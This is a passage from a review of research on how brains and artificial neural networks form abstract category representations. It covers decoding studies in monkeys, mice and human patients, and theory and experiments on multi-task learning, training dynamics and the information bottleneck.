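Writers often assert the benefit of abstraction anyway. *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain* states that generalisation is "required to survive" in a changing environment, citing experiments on what flies and bees can learn. In the simulations, the prototype model's lead of four percentage points came from an assumption about hesitant choices. If that lead carried over to hunting, an insect-eating bat might catch 120 more mosquitoes a night, but this figure is not based on observations of bats.

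To measure the benefit of category learning, researchers could test wild animals on a category task, release them and count their surviving offspring. Individuals seem to differ enough for this, since Castro and colleagues' slowest pigeon took seven times as long to learn as the fastest. But a bird that sorts well may also have sharper eyes, learn everything faster or be healthier, and any of these could explain why it has more chicks. The researchers would have to measure those traits too.

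Breeding experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenter controls which behaviour selection favours. Rioux and colleagues mention work with fruit flies that has identified environments in which animals evolve to learn some associations more readily than others. That work concerns single associations, but a similar experiment could test categories. Experimenters could keep some fly populations where whole groups of odours share a consequence, and others where each odour has its own. After many generations, they could compare how far flies from each population apply what they learn about one odour to the rest of its group.

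## Recordings of categories and abstract variables in brains

A mouse that sorts striped patterns by angle gives the same response whatever their spacing. Its behaviour doesn't show whether its brain has discarded the spacing or still encodes it without letting it affect the response. If the rule changes to depend on spacing, the regions that choose the response have to use this information differently, and any earlier regions that discard it have to change too.

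Fine electrodes record the spikes (electrical pulses) of single neurons, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect measure of the activity of many thousands of neurons. Researchers then fit a decoder to see which variables they can recover from the activity. If the decoder recovers a variable, the activity contains information about it, but the rest of the brain may not use that information.

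### Training a decoder on red and testing it on blue

Suppose an animal sees red and blue squares and circles while researchers record two neurons. The table gives each neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, under three possible codes.

| Item | Separate code | Shared code | Pooled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 10, 0 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |
| Red circle | 20, 0 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| Blue square | 0, 10 | 5, 15 | 10, 5 |
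| Blue circle | 0, 20 | 15, 20 | 20, 10 |

In the separate code, the first neuron signals the shape of red things and the second the shape of blue things. A decoder trained on all four items can add the two rates and classify an item as a circle when the sum is above 15. It would classify every held-back trial with the same four items correctly. In the harder cross-condition test, a decoder trained only on red items learns that the first neuron fires above 15 for circles. That neuron is silent for blue items, so the decoder classifies both of them as squares and is right half the time, no better than guessing.

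In the shared code, changing a square into a circle adds 10 to the first rate and 5 to the second, whatever the colour. A decoder trained on red items can compute 2r₁ + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. This sum is 25 for the red square and 50 for the red circle, so the threshold can go halfway, at 37.5. The blue square and blue circle also give 25 and 50, so the decoder classifies both correctly. A colour decoder trained on squares also works on circles, because 2r₂ − r₁ is 0 for both red items and 25 for both blue ones. Both variables are abstract, although neither neuron specialises in shape or colour.

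Researchers can also decode shape from the pooled code, but the code has lost colour. To find out whether a brain has discarded detail, they therefore also have to check what else they can decode.

The shared code has a weakness of its own. Suppose the animal gets food only for red circles and blue squares. Each neuron's rates for those two items add up to 25, and so do its rates for the other two. Any weighted sum of the rates therefore has the same average for the rewarded pair as for the unrewarded pair, so no threshold can separate them. Adding a third neuron that fires at 5 for red circles and blue squares, and is otherwise silent, solves the problem. A shape decoder trained on red items would now compute 2r₁ + r₂ + r₃ with a threshold of 40. The blue square gives 30 and the blue circle 50, so the decoder still classifies both correctly. A brain with this code could apply a category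 to new cases and also respond to particular combinations, which would avoid much of the trade-off that Nurisso and colleagues described.

### Monkeys with two hidden sets of rules

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for codes like this in two rhesus monkeys. A monkey held down a button while one of four images appeared. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses earned a drink for two of the images and nothing for the others. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, and so did the rewards for two of the images. Each set of rules was a context, and in the trials the team analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied.

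The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on the other images, which they had not yet seen under the changed rules. They seem to have inferred from one surprise that all the rules had changed.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons, with 629 in the hippocampus (a region important for memory), 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, to whether a correct response earned a drink (its value) and to the correct action. The team tested all 35, so it did not have to assume which variables the brain represents abstractly.

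Just before an image appeared, ordinary decoders could recover most of the 35 divisions, but very few divisions passed the cross-condition test. Context and the value of the previous trial passed in all three regions. The previous action passed in the two frontal regions but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could recover it there. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions was between 0.70 and 0.75, where chance is 0.5. This accuracy is significantly higher than a code like the shared one in the table would allow, so these regions kept detail as well as the abstract variables.

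The format changed once the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder still recovered context about 90 per cent of the time, but a decoder trained in some conditions and tested in others did no better than chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the region was then mixing context with the identity of the image. The monkey had to combine the two to choose correctly, because the same image required release in one context and holding in the other. Rewarding red circles and blue squares poses the same problem. An abstract format may be more useful for holding a variable ready than for making the decision.

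The abstract format was associated with better performance. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, the cross-condition score for context was significantly lower in all three regions, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively. These drops were nearly as large as those in the cross-condition score in the two frontal regions, but they were not significant because the estimates were about three times as variable. The results could mean that errors depend on the format of the information about context rather than the amount, but the monkeys may simply have had less of that information when they made mistakes.

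This is also only a correlation. A distracted monkey might make more errors and have a less orderly code without one causing the other. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey could in principle solve the task by memorising a large table of trial sequences, without an abstract code for context. The "new" conditions were also new only to the decoder, because the monkeys had practised every condition many times.

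### People who work out the rules

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis, Minxha and colleagues studied people learning a similar task. The 17 patients already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their epilepsy. Each image called for a left or right response and earned 5 or 25 cents, and both the response and the reward depended on a hidden context (described in the team's own summary, *The shape of our thoughts*). The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six regions. The hippocampus represented context in an abstract format only when patients could infer the changed rules. The other five regions did not show this effect, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had found abstract codes for context in all three regions they studied in monkeys.

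In some sessions the experimenters explained the rules instead of leaving patients to discover them, and the same kind of code appeared. Instruction was therefore enough to produce the code. But because instruction changed what patients knew, how they responded and how their neurons fired at the same time, this result does not show that the format of the code made the inference possible.

The human brain can also represent a variable and its context with different neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports largely separate groups of neurons for pictures and for the questions that gave the pictures context. The code for pictures generalised across questions, the code for questions generalised across pictures, and both varied with performance. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question.

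A stricter test puts people in conditions that are new to them. Vaidya, Jones and colleagues did this without giving feedback in *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (2021), so participants had to rely on what they had already learned about the task's structure. The fMRI scans showed a code for that structure in the left mid-lateral prefrontal cortex.

### Problems that share a structure

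An animal can also carry over the structure of a whole problem to a new one. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave nine mice a series of ten problems. In each problem, a mouse poked its nose into a starting port and then into one of two others, one of which gave a reward more often. Once the mouse was choosing the better port 75 per cent of the time, the two ports swapped reward rates. After ten reversals, the mouse moved on to a new problem with the ports in different places.

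As the mice went from problem to problem, they adapted to reversals faster and made fewer pokes in the wrong order. At first they took many reversals to learn the sequence for a new layout, but by the end of training they learned it within a single reversal.

Samborska and colleagues then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in the hippocampus of three others, while the animals worked through up to three layouts per session. Some prefrontal neurons fired at the starting port wherever it was, and others fired when a reward came from any port. Hippocampal neurons more often fired at one particular physical port, or changed what they responded to when the layout changed. The hippocampus encoded the same events in every layout but tended to use different neurons for them, similar to the separate code in the table.

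This looks like the reverse of the result in human patients, where only the hippocampus had the abstract code. But the patients stayed in front of the same screen, while the ports changed position in the mouse experiment, and many hippocampal neurons in rodents respond to places. The region with the more general code may depend on what has to stay the same.

The mice had stopped improving before the recordings began, so the study can't show whether the general prefrontal code developed as they got better. The team also didn't interfere with either region. Samborska and colleagues cite experiments in which interfering with the hippocampus was most disruptive when animals had to infer new rules, but disabling a region removes everything it encodes. To test the format itself, an experimenter would have to alter the activity so that, for example, a decoder could still recover shape within each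 colour but no longer transfer from red to blue, and then check whether the animal also stopped transferring what it had learned.

### A map that appears days later

Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, found evidence that such a code can take days to form. Their 23 participants learned which of 17 objects were linked to each other, like stations on a railway map. They learned two maps with the same layout of links but the objects in different positions, so a ring on one map might be where a bed was on the other. They had a brain scan after three days of training, and all but one had a second scan one to seven days later.

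Baram and colleagues used repetition suppression, the drop in a region's response to an item when it has just processed something similar. If a region represents positions separately from the objects in them, it should respond less to the ring on the first map after the bed on the second, because their positions match. The medial prefrontal cortex showed this drop in the second session but not in the first. A second analysis compared patterns of activity across the region and also found a stronger shared map in the second session, but it used the same scans and an area the team had selected using the first analysis.

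Between the two scans, participants also got better at judging distances on the maps. But Baram and colleagues did not test whether people with a clearer shared map improved more, and the task required only knowledge of each map separately. They propose adding a third map with the same layout to see whether the shared code helps people learn it. They attribute the change to consolidation, the gradual reorganisation of memories after learning. Practice is another possible cause, because people saw 544 objects during the first scan. A group that waited the same number of days without the first scan would help to separate the two causes.

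The team found no shared map in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus and often gives weak fMRI signals. However, in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) report abstract structural knowledge there, so the location of such codes is still uncertain.

### Self, prey, predator and gaze

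A brain that follows several moving things has to tell them apart, but it would also benefit from applying what it knows about space to all of them. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase fleeing squares around a screen. Most trials had two prey to choose from, and five patients were also sometimes chased by a predator.

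About 30 per cent of the neurons tracked the patient's own position on the screen, 26 per cent tracked the prey the patient went on to catch, and 19 per cent tracked the other prey. Of the 176 neurons recorded in the version with a predator, a third tracked the predator. Many neurons tracked more than one of these. The patterns of activity for the different characters were mostly independent of one another, so a decoder could distinguish the characters.

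For the cross-condition test, the team trained a decoder to tell left from right using activity related to one position, then tested it on activity related to another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Self | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Self | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

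The two lowest scores are significantly below chance, which means that the code for the unchosen prey was partly reversed, with left and right swapped. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalisation because the two codes are systematically related. But using the same readout for both would give the wrong position for the unchosen prey most of the time. Correcting this would require a signal identifying the prey, so that the answer could be reversed for the unchosen one. By the usual definition, which requires the same readout to work in both cases, the position code is abstract across self, gaze and chosen prey, but not the unchosen prey. There were too few data to test the predator.

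The gaze results come from only a few patients. They mostly looked at their own character or at the prey they were chasing, so the researchers had to use statistics to separate closely related signals. The researchers did not report whether patients with a more general code caught more prey. They manipulated what appeared on the screen but not the code, so the study describes how a brain can share a map among several things but doesn't show that sharing it helps.

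### Categories that begin with an action

All of these studies look for a category or variable in brain activity that follows, or at least depends on, sensory input. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, argue that categories shape sensory processing from the start. They use the example of meeting a cat to contrast this with what they call the traditional view, which is as follows.

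1. Sensory regions detect simple features, such as edges and tones.
2. Later regions combine the features into a compressed summary of the animal.
3. The brain compares the summary with a stored prototype or with remembered examples, and recognises a cat.
4. It chooses an action, such as reaching down to stroke the cat.

In Barrett and Miller's account, the brain uses similar past situations and the body's present needs to prepare broad plans of action before it has identified anything. Feedback signals carry these plans from the limbic cortex, which helps control the internal organs, towards the sensory regions, and the signals become more detailed on the way. There they meet the incoming signals and influence which differences the brain keeps and which it ignores. A mismatch between the two produces an error signal, from which the brain can learn. Barrett and Miller think the main purpose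 of this process is allostasis, preparing for the body's needs before they arise.

On this view, a category is something the brain does in a particular situation, and the same object can fall under different categories. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* gives the example of a bruised apple, which is much-needed food to someone exhausted and hungry but poor fruit to someone who has just eaten. Preparing an action in advance could also save time. Miller told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the brain takes several hundred milliseconds to process things while the world keeps changing.

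The evidence for their account comes mostly from anatomy and timing. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical region to receive most signals from the eyes, around 90 per cent of synapses carry feedback from other parts of the cortex. Feedback also reaches the retina and the olfactory bulb, so signals may be altered before they reach the cortex. Neurons in the cortex respond differently to the same feature in different contexts, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of feature detectors. Feedback signals also oscillate more slowly than incoming ones, so they could provide a context in which the brain processes the faster signals.

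These findings make it very unlikely that signals travel in only one direction, but they are weaker evidence about which direction matters more. The number of synapses is a poor measure of influence, since a few strong connections can have more effect than many weak ones. Barrett and Miller themselves describe one set of inputs from the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, as "drivers".

Some recordings also support the rival account. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) reported an fMRI study using images in which an object's shape did not predict its category. Information about shape decreased from the primary visual cortex to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, while information about category increased, as one would expect if the brain extracts features first. But fMRI is too slow to show whether feedback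 had already shaped the early responses.

The monkey recordings, which have much finer time resolution, give some support to each side. Context could be decoded before the image appeared, as Barrett and Miller would expect if the brain prepares in advance. After the image appeared, its identity could be decoded very slightly before the expected reward and the planned action. In this task, the monkey seems to have held the context ready and then needed the image to choose its response.

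In *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information* (Dick, 2026), people learned to sort unfamiliar "alien" sounds by the speaker's identity. The useful information was in one of two frequency bands, and the auditory cortex prioritised that band only in people who became expert. So learned categories can change how sensory regions process signals. The priority remained when the same people sorted the sounds by the alien's size, although the information in that band was irrelevant to size. A category built entirely for the current task should have changed with the task, so this result favours a lasting, learned category.

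The two accounts may also be more similar than they seem. Barrett told MIT that "Action planning comes first. Perception comes second", but she told Quanta Magazine that any choice of starting point, including the limbic cortex, is arbitrary. If the signals form a loop, it would be useful to measure how much a prepared action changes the earliest response to the same sight or sound. An experimenter could keep the signal fixed, vary an animal's hunger or its planned response, and record the first few tens of milliseconds of activity.

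Barrett and Miller describe categorisation as a powerful adaptive advantage, but they infer this from how brains are built and do not compare animals that categorise more with animals that categorise less. They expect the best level of detail to depend on the task, and they associate depression with categories that are too broad and some forms of autism with too much reliance on sensory detail. Their interpretation of depression and autism supports the conditional version of the claim but does not test it.

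Their account changes what "abstraction from raw signals" can mean. If feedback alters signals as early as the retina, the cortex may never hold a neutral record of the world for the brain to simplify, although the phrase suggests one. The raw signal is then what reaches the sensor, and abstraction describes how the brain's later states relate to it. This definition doesn't imply that grouping is a separate, later step.

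The change also affects the data-processing inequality, which applies to a category worked out from the raw signal X alone. If the brain also uses what it already has in memory, M, the limit on how much information the category C can carry about the state of the world S becomes

I(S; C) ≤ I(S; X, M),

which can be higher. At dusk, a bird may be able to see only that a berry is dark and round, which fits both an edible kind and a poisonous one. If it remembers that this bush fed it yesterday, "edible" can carry more information about the berry than the bird's eyes have just supplied.

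## How neural networks come to represent shared categories

Researchers can easily train many copies of an artificial network on different tasks or data and check which of them form an abstract representation, even though the training never directly rewards one. With an animal, they can record only the neural codes that evolution and experience have produced, and they cannot rerun its life with one thing changed.

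A network trained on a single classification mostly learns to pool the members of each category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs, then measured their activity as images changed gradually from one category into another. Neighbouring images produced more distinct patterns of activity near the boundary between two categories than well inside one, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. This suits the task, because a small change to an image can alter the correct answer only near a boundary. But a network trained only to recognise edible berries in this way also blurs differences among them that another task might depend on.

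### Learning several tasks at once

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) first claimed that training on several tasks is enough to produce an abstract representation. They defined each stimulus by the values of five underlying variables, which for a berry could be redness, size, softness, sweetness and bitterness. A first network turned these values into a tangled input, in which only about 4 per cent of the units were active for any one stimulus. The input kept the information about all five variables, but a decoder trained to read one of them from half of the possible stimuli did much worse on the other half.

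Johnston and Fusi then trained a second network to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus from this input. Each question divided the five-dimensional space in two with a random flat boundary, for example by asking whether a berry's sweetness and softness together outweighed its bitterness. After training, they applied two versions of the cross-condition test to the last layer before the output. In the first, a classifier learned a new question from half of the stimuli and had to answer it for the other half. In the second, stricter version, a decoder had to give the exact value of a variable for stimuli in the half it had not seen, although the network had learned only from yes-or-no answers.

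A network trained on one question kept little information except the answer. As the number of questions rose past the number of variables, the classifier's and decoder's scores both levelled off near their maximum. The classifier was more than 90 per cent correct on the unseen half with eight questions, and the decoder explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in the variable it predicted with nine. Training a network on ten questions also made new ones easier to learn. A classifier that used the network's last layer learned a new question from a few examples almost as well as one that received the five variables directly.

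This happens because the answers to a hundred such questions still depend on only five numbers, so training strengthens about five directions of activity that all the questions can share. To test this, Johnston and Fusi removed what the questions had in common. They divided the stimuli into blocks and randomly assigned each block to "yes" or "no", so that learning one question barely helped with the next. Networks trained only on these random questions did not form an abstract representation of the variables. But when a network also had to learn 15 of the original questions, its representation was strongly abstract, even with more than 45 random questions in the training.

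The result also held in more complex conditions. When each question applied to only part of the range of stimuli, as a test of ripeness might apply to only one kind of fruit, the network needed 14 questions instead of eight or nine. With reinforcement learning it needed about ten, although it failed to learn some of them in the time allowed. Johnston and Fusi also used pictures of chairs and simple shapes, first processed by a network trained to recognise objects. That network's representation of position, size and rotation was not abstract, but became abstract after further training on questions about these variables. For types of chair left out of the further training, the classifier still transferred well, but the decoder was less successful at recovering exact values.

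Johnston and Fusi built the five variables into the questions, and networks trained on random questions did not discover them. The experiments therefore don't show that a network will discover the important variables whatever task it is trained on. An animal's situation is like that of the successful networks only if its decisions depend on the same few properties of the world.

### Why the number of tasks has to match the number of variables

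Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) formalized and proved this observation in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*. Their agent receives a series of noisy observations of a stimulus and gives, for each question, the probability that the answer is yes. Its internal state must contain the best available estimate of every underlying variable if three conditions hold: there are at least as many questions as variables, the boundaries between yes and no point in enough different directions, and the agent's probabilities are the best possible. If the output function is S-shaped, as is common, a linear decoder can approximately recover that estimate.

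The proof is geometric. Suppose that berries vary in softness, x₁, and sweetness, x₂, and that after several observations the agent's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The first question is whether x₁ is above 0.1. If the correct probability is 84 per cent, the agent's best estimate must lie one standard deviation above the boundary, so x₁ = 0.3, but x₂ could still be anything. The second question is whether 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is above 0.1. If the correct probability is again 84 per cent, then 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0.3, which gives x₂ = 0.15. Each probability determines the estimate's distance from one line, and the two distances together determine the point. In the same way, five variables need five distances.

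Once the point's position is determined, the agent can also answer questions it was never trained on. The proof is less surprising than it sounds, because perfect probabilities for five well-chosen boundaries already contain the same information as five coordinates. The experiments are needed to show that ordinary training gets close to this solution.

The argument's guarantee depends on noise. Without noise, an ideal agent would be certain of every answer, and its answers would show only which side of the boundary a stimulus is on. In the experiments, more noise during training led to better transfer, and a network trained on three questions with extra noise could match one trained on twelve with less noise. But Johnston and Fusi's networks formed abstract representations without noisy observations.

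Vafidis and colleagues compared several kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network takes the observations one at a time and updates an internal state after each. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can draw on all the observations so far and learns how much weight to give each. With two variables, a decoder trained on a recurrent network's activity over three quarters of the range and tested on the remaining quarter had a median r² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction. For a decoder trained on the whole range, the median was 0.97.

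Transformers and recurrent networks both transferred poorly when there were fewer questions than variables. Transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many questions as variables. Recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables, and they needed many more questions than variables before they encoded the variables at right angles to one another. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, did best on the two-variable problem, but transformers had the advantage of needing fewer questions. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this advantage might explain transformers' "unique world understanding abilities", which is a large step from experiments with artificial stimuli.

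### Why training prefers a shared code

A network can classify every input correctly without an abstract representation. If berries are red or blue and also edible or poisonous, a network could represent the four kinds as the corners of a square or of a tetrahedron. A linear decoder can read colour and edibility from either arrangement. The square is abstract because the step from poisonous to edible has the same direction for red berries as for blue ones, which is not true of the tetrahedron.

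To discourage overfitting, researchers often add a small penalty for large weights to the error that training reduces. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved that this penalty determines which representation a network learns.

Suppose the four kinds of berry arrive as four unrelated input patterns of equal strength, and the network has four hidden units. It could use one unit for each kind, such as "red and edible", but every unit must then connect to both outputs, which takes eight connections. Or it could use one unit each for "red", "blue", "edible" and "poisonous", which takes only four connections to the outputs. The units in the second network need larger input weights, because each must respond to two kinds of berry. If we make all the weights as small as possible while keeping the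 answers perfect, the squared weights add up to about 10.1 in the first network and 8.8 in the second, so the penalty favours the abstract code.

Wang and colleagues show that this holds for any number of yes-or-no labels, as long as every combination of labels is equally common. In a network with one hidden layer and at least two hidden units for each label, every solution that minimizes the sum of error and penalty is abstract. This result requires that the inputs either be unrelated to one another or reflect the labels at least as strongly as they reflect other differences.

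Unrelated inputs help even though they contain no hint of the categories. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because such inputs leave the hidden layer free to take its structure from the tasks. They propose that brains may do something similar by first representing stimuli with very different patterns of activity, perhaps in the hippocampus, and then grouping them.

In these ideal solutions, all members of a class also produce exactly the same activity. The network can apply what it has learned about edibility to berries of either colour, but it can't tell two red edible berries apart. These solutions combine pooling with abstract representation, which results in the loss of identification that Nurisso and colleagues calculated.

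Examining hidden units one at a time can miss the categories that a network represents. With ReLU, a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, each hidden unit in the ideal solution responds to one label. With S-shaped functions, units generally respond to mixtures of labels, but the code as a whole is just as abstract.

### How abstraction changes during training

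Training seldom brings real networks to the best possible solution. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained an image network on pictures of coloured shapes. Its abstraction rose and fell during training and levelled off well short of perfect. They then worked out the whole course of training for a simpler network.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks encode high-level concepts as directions in their activity. If a language model encodes gender this way, its representations of "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as those of "man" and "woman". Many methods for reading or steering a language model's internal activity depend on such directions being the same in different contexts.

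Yang and colleagues measure how far this is true with an abstraction score. Suppose a network sees squares and circles in red and blue. Let u_red be the difference between its average activity for red squares and for red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue ones. The score for shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

Parallel directions score 1, directions at right angles score 0, and opposite directions score −1. In the brain-recording example, the shared two-neuron code scores 1 and the separate one scores 0.

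We can split each difference into a part s that is the same for both colours and a part e that reverses with colour, so that u_red = s + e and u_blue = s − e. If s and e are at right angles, the score becomes

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖e‖² / ‖s‖².

Yang and colleagues call ν an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, where "noise" means the part of the difference between squares and circles that depends on their colour, not random error. The inputs and the targets (the outputs that the network should learn to give) have their own ratios, ν_x and ν_y.

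In the simplest version of the theory, the network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, and its output weights are always the best ones for its current hidden layer. The score at the end of training is then

α = (1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν_x ν_y).

For example, if ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.16, then r is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This lies between the scores of the raw inputs (0.60) and the targets (0.72). If the targets are clean labels, ν_y is zero and the score is 1, no matter how tangled the inputs are. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result.

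The square root comes from how the two parts grow. While both are small, each grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. In the example, the colour-dependent part grows at 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 times the rate of the shared part, so the shared part quickly gets far ahead. Each part's growth slows as it gets stronger, so the weaker part then begins to catch up. The ratio between them eventually settles at √0.04, or 0.2.

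The network can therefore become more abstract during training than it is at the end, depending on the initial scale of its weights. If they start very small, the shared part has a long time to outgrow the rest, and the score comes close to 1. If they start large, the score never rises above its final value of 0.67. Smaller initial weights also keep the score near its peak for longer, without limit, so a network that starts with small enough weights could look permanently abstract in a training run of any practical length.

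The score matters because it predicts transfer. Suppose a decoder learns to tell squares from circles using red items, and an experimenter then applies it to blue ones, placing its threshold halfway between the average blue square and the average blue circle. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−dα),

where d is the distance between those two averages divided by twice the standard deviation of the activity along the decoder's direction. If this separation is 2, the decoder makes about 2 per cent errors when α is 1, 9 per cent when α is 0.67 and 50 per cent when α is 0. In the last case it does no better than guessing, although a decoder trained on blue items would be 98 per cent accurate.

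Angles alone do not determine how well a network transfers, because a network with a perfect score still transfers badly if d is small. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a formula by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung that uses four geometric properties to predict how well a representation generalises.

### Depth, nonlinearity and large models

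Adding layers moves the final score away from that of the inputs and towards that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the ratio in the last one is

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

In the example, the score is 0.67 with one hidden layer and 0.71 with six, and no number of layers can raise it above 0.72. Depth raises the score only because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the inputs were more abstract, extra layers would lower it. Within one network, the score changes gradually from layer to layer in the same direction. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found in recordings from macaques that two visual concepts were more abstract in the inferotemporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area.

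Nonlinear networks with one S-shaped function behave much like the linear model, but in ReLU networks the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even with clean labels, it reaches 1 only if ν_x is at most 1, meaning that the shared part of the difference is at least as strong in the inputs as the colour-dependent part. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for ReLU networks also stops at ν_x = 1. If the colour-dependent part dominates completely, the score falls to −1, and a decoder trained on red items would get most blue ones wrong. Yang and colleagues conjecture that dependence on the inputs is useful for tasks such as predicting the next word, where nobody can design clean targets.

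They also proved that in very wide networks, if the abstraction score is positive just before either function is applied, it is the same or lower just after. This result covers only the single step of applying the function. It is compatible with the success of nonlinear networks because, over the whole of training, a nonlinear function also affects what the weights learn.

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions about depth and initial scale by training small image networks on coloured shapes. Although the networks did not meet the theory's assumptions, abstraction was still greater in deeper networks and in later layers, and its peak was lower when the initial weights were larger.

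Researchers tested the result about nonlinear functions on two large open models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. They removed the nonlinear function just before the layer they were measuring (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU), so that signals passed unchanged. In DINOv3, this improved or preserved the abstraction of shape at every layer. In Gemma 4, they studied 18 concepts that distinguish two languages, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, using 80 word pairs for each. Abstraction increased for all 18. Decoders transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. These results support the claim about nonlinear functions but do not test the formula for the end of training, which would require the ratios ν_x and ν_y for the models' training data.

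### A task made of three rules

Recombining whole rules is harder than applying a decoder trained on red to blue. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a task that combined a rule about what to attend to, a logical rule and a rule about which finger to use. There were four rules of each kind, giving 64 combinations. People who had practised four combinations scored 88 per cent on those and 84 per cent on new ones, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

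Networks that had not learned the rules beforehand scored 23 per cent on the full task. Training them first on single rules made their representations much more abstract but raised their accuracy only to 32 per cent. A network can have a more abstract representation and still be bad at combining what it has learned. During longer preliminary training that also included pairs of rules, abstraction and accuracy on unseen combinations rose together. But this training also taught the networks more about the rules themselves, so the correlation doesn't show how much the abstraction itself helped.

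### The dispute over compression

An older theory, the information bottleneck, attributes generalisation to losing information. In this theory, I(X; T) is the amount of information a layer's activity T carries about the input X, and I(T; Y) is the amount it carries about the correct answer Y. An ideal layer would keep I(T; Y) high and make I(X; T) as small as possible. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) describes a 2017 study in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that deep networks do this in two phases. Both quantities first rise as the network fits its examples, and later I(X; T) falls. They argued that this late compression is the reason deep networks generalise well. If they were right, the pooling of inputs would explain much of deep learning's success.

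Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that whether a network compressed its inputs depended on its activation function. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. Networks with the widely used ReLU function did not compress their inputs, yet they generalised well. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a tanh network trained on only 30 per cent of the data compressed its inputs but generalised badly. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

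The measured compression may reflect how researchers estimated information rather than an actual loss of it. In a network without randomness, different inputs usually produce slightly different activity, so the exact activity still identifies the input. To get a useful estimate, researchers sorted activity into bins and treated everything in a bin as identical. As training makes the weights of a tanh network larger, more of its activity moves to the two flat ends of the function and falls into the same few bins. The estimated information then drops, even though the fine differences remain. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) also concludes that compression in the tanh networks was not a genuine information effect.

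Saxe and colleagues found that when only some of the input mattered for the task, networks did compress the irrelevant part, but they did so while fitting the examples and not in a later phase. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used better estimates and found compression with other activation functions too, although only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. This is compatible with Saxe and colleagues' counterexamples because there can be other ways to control that error.

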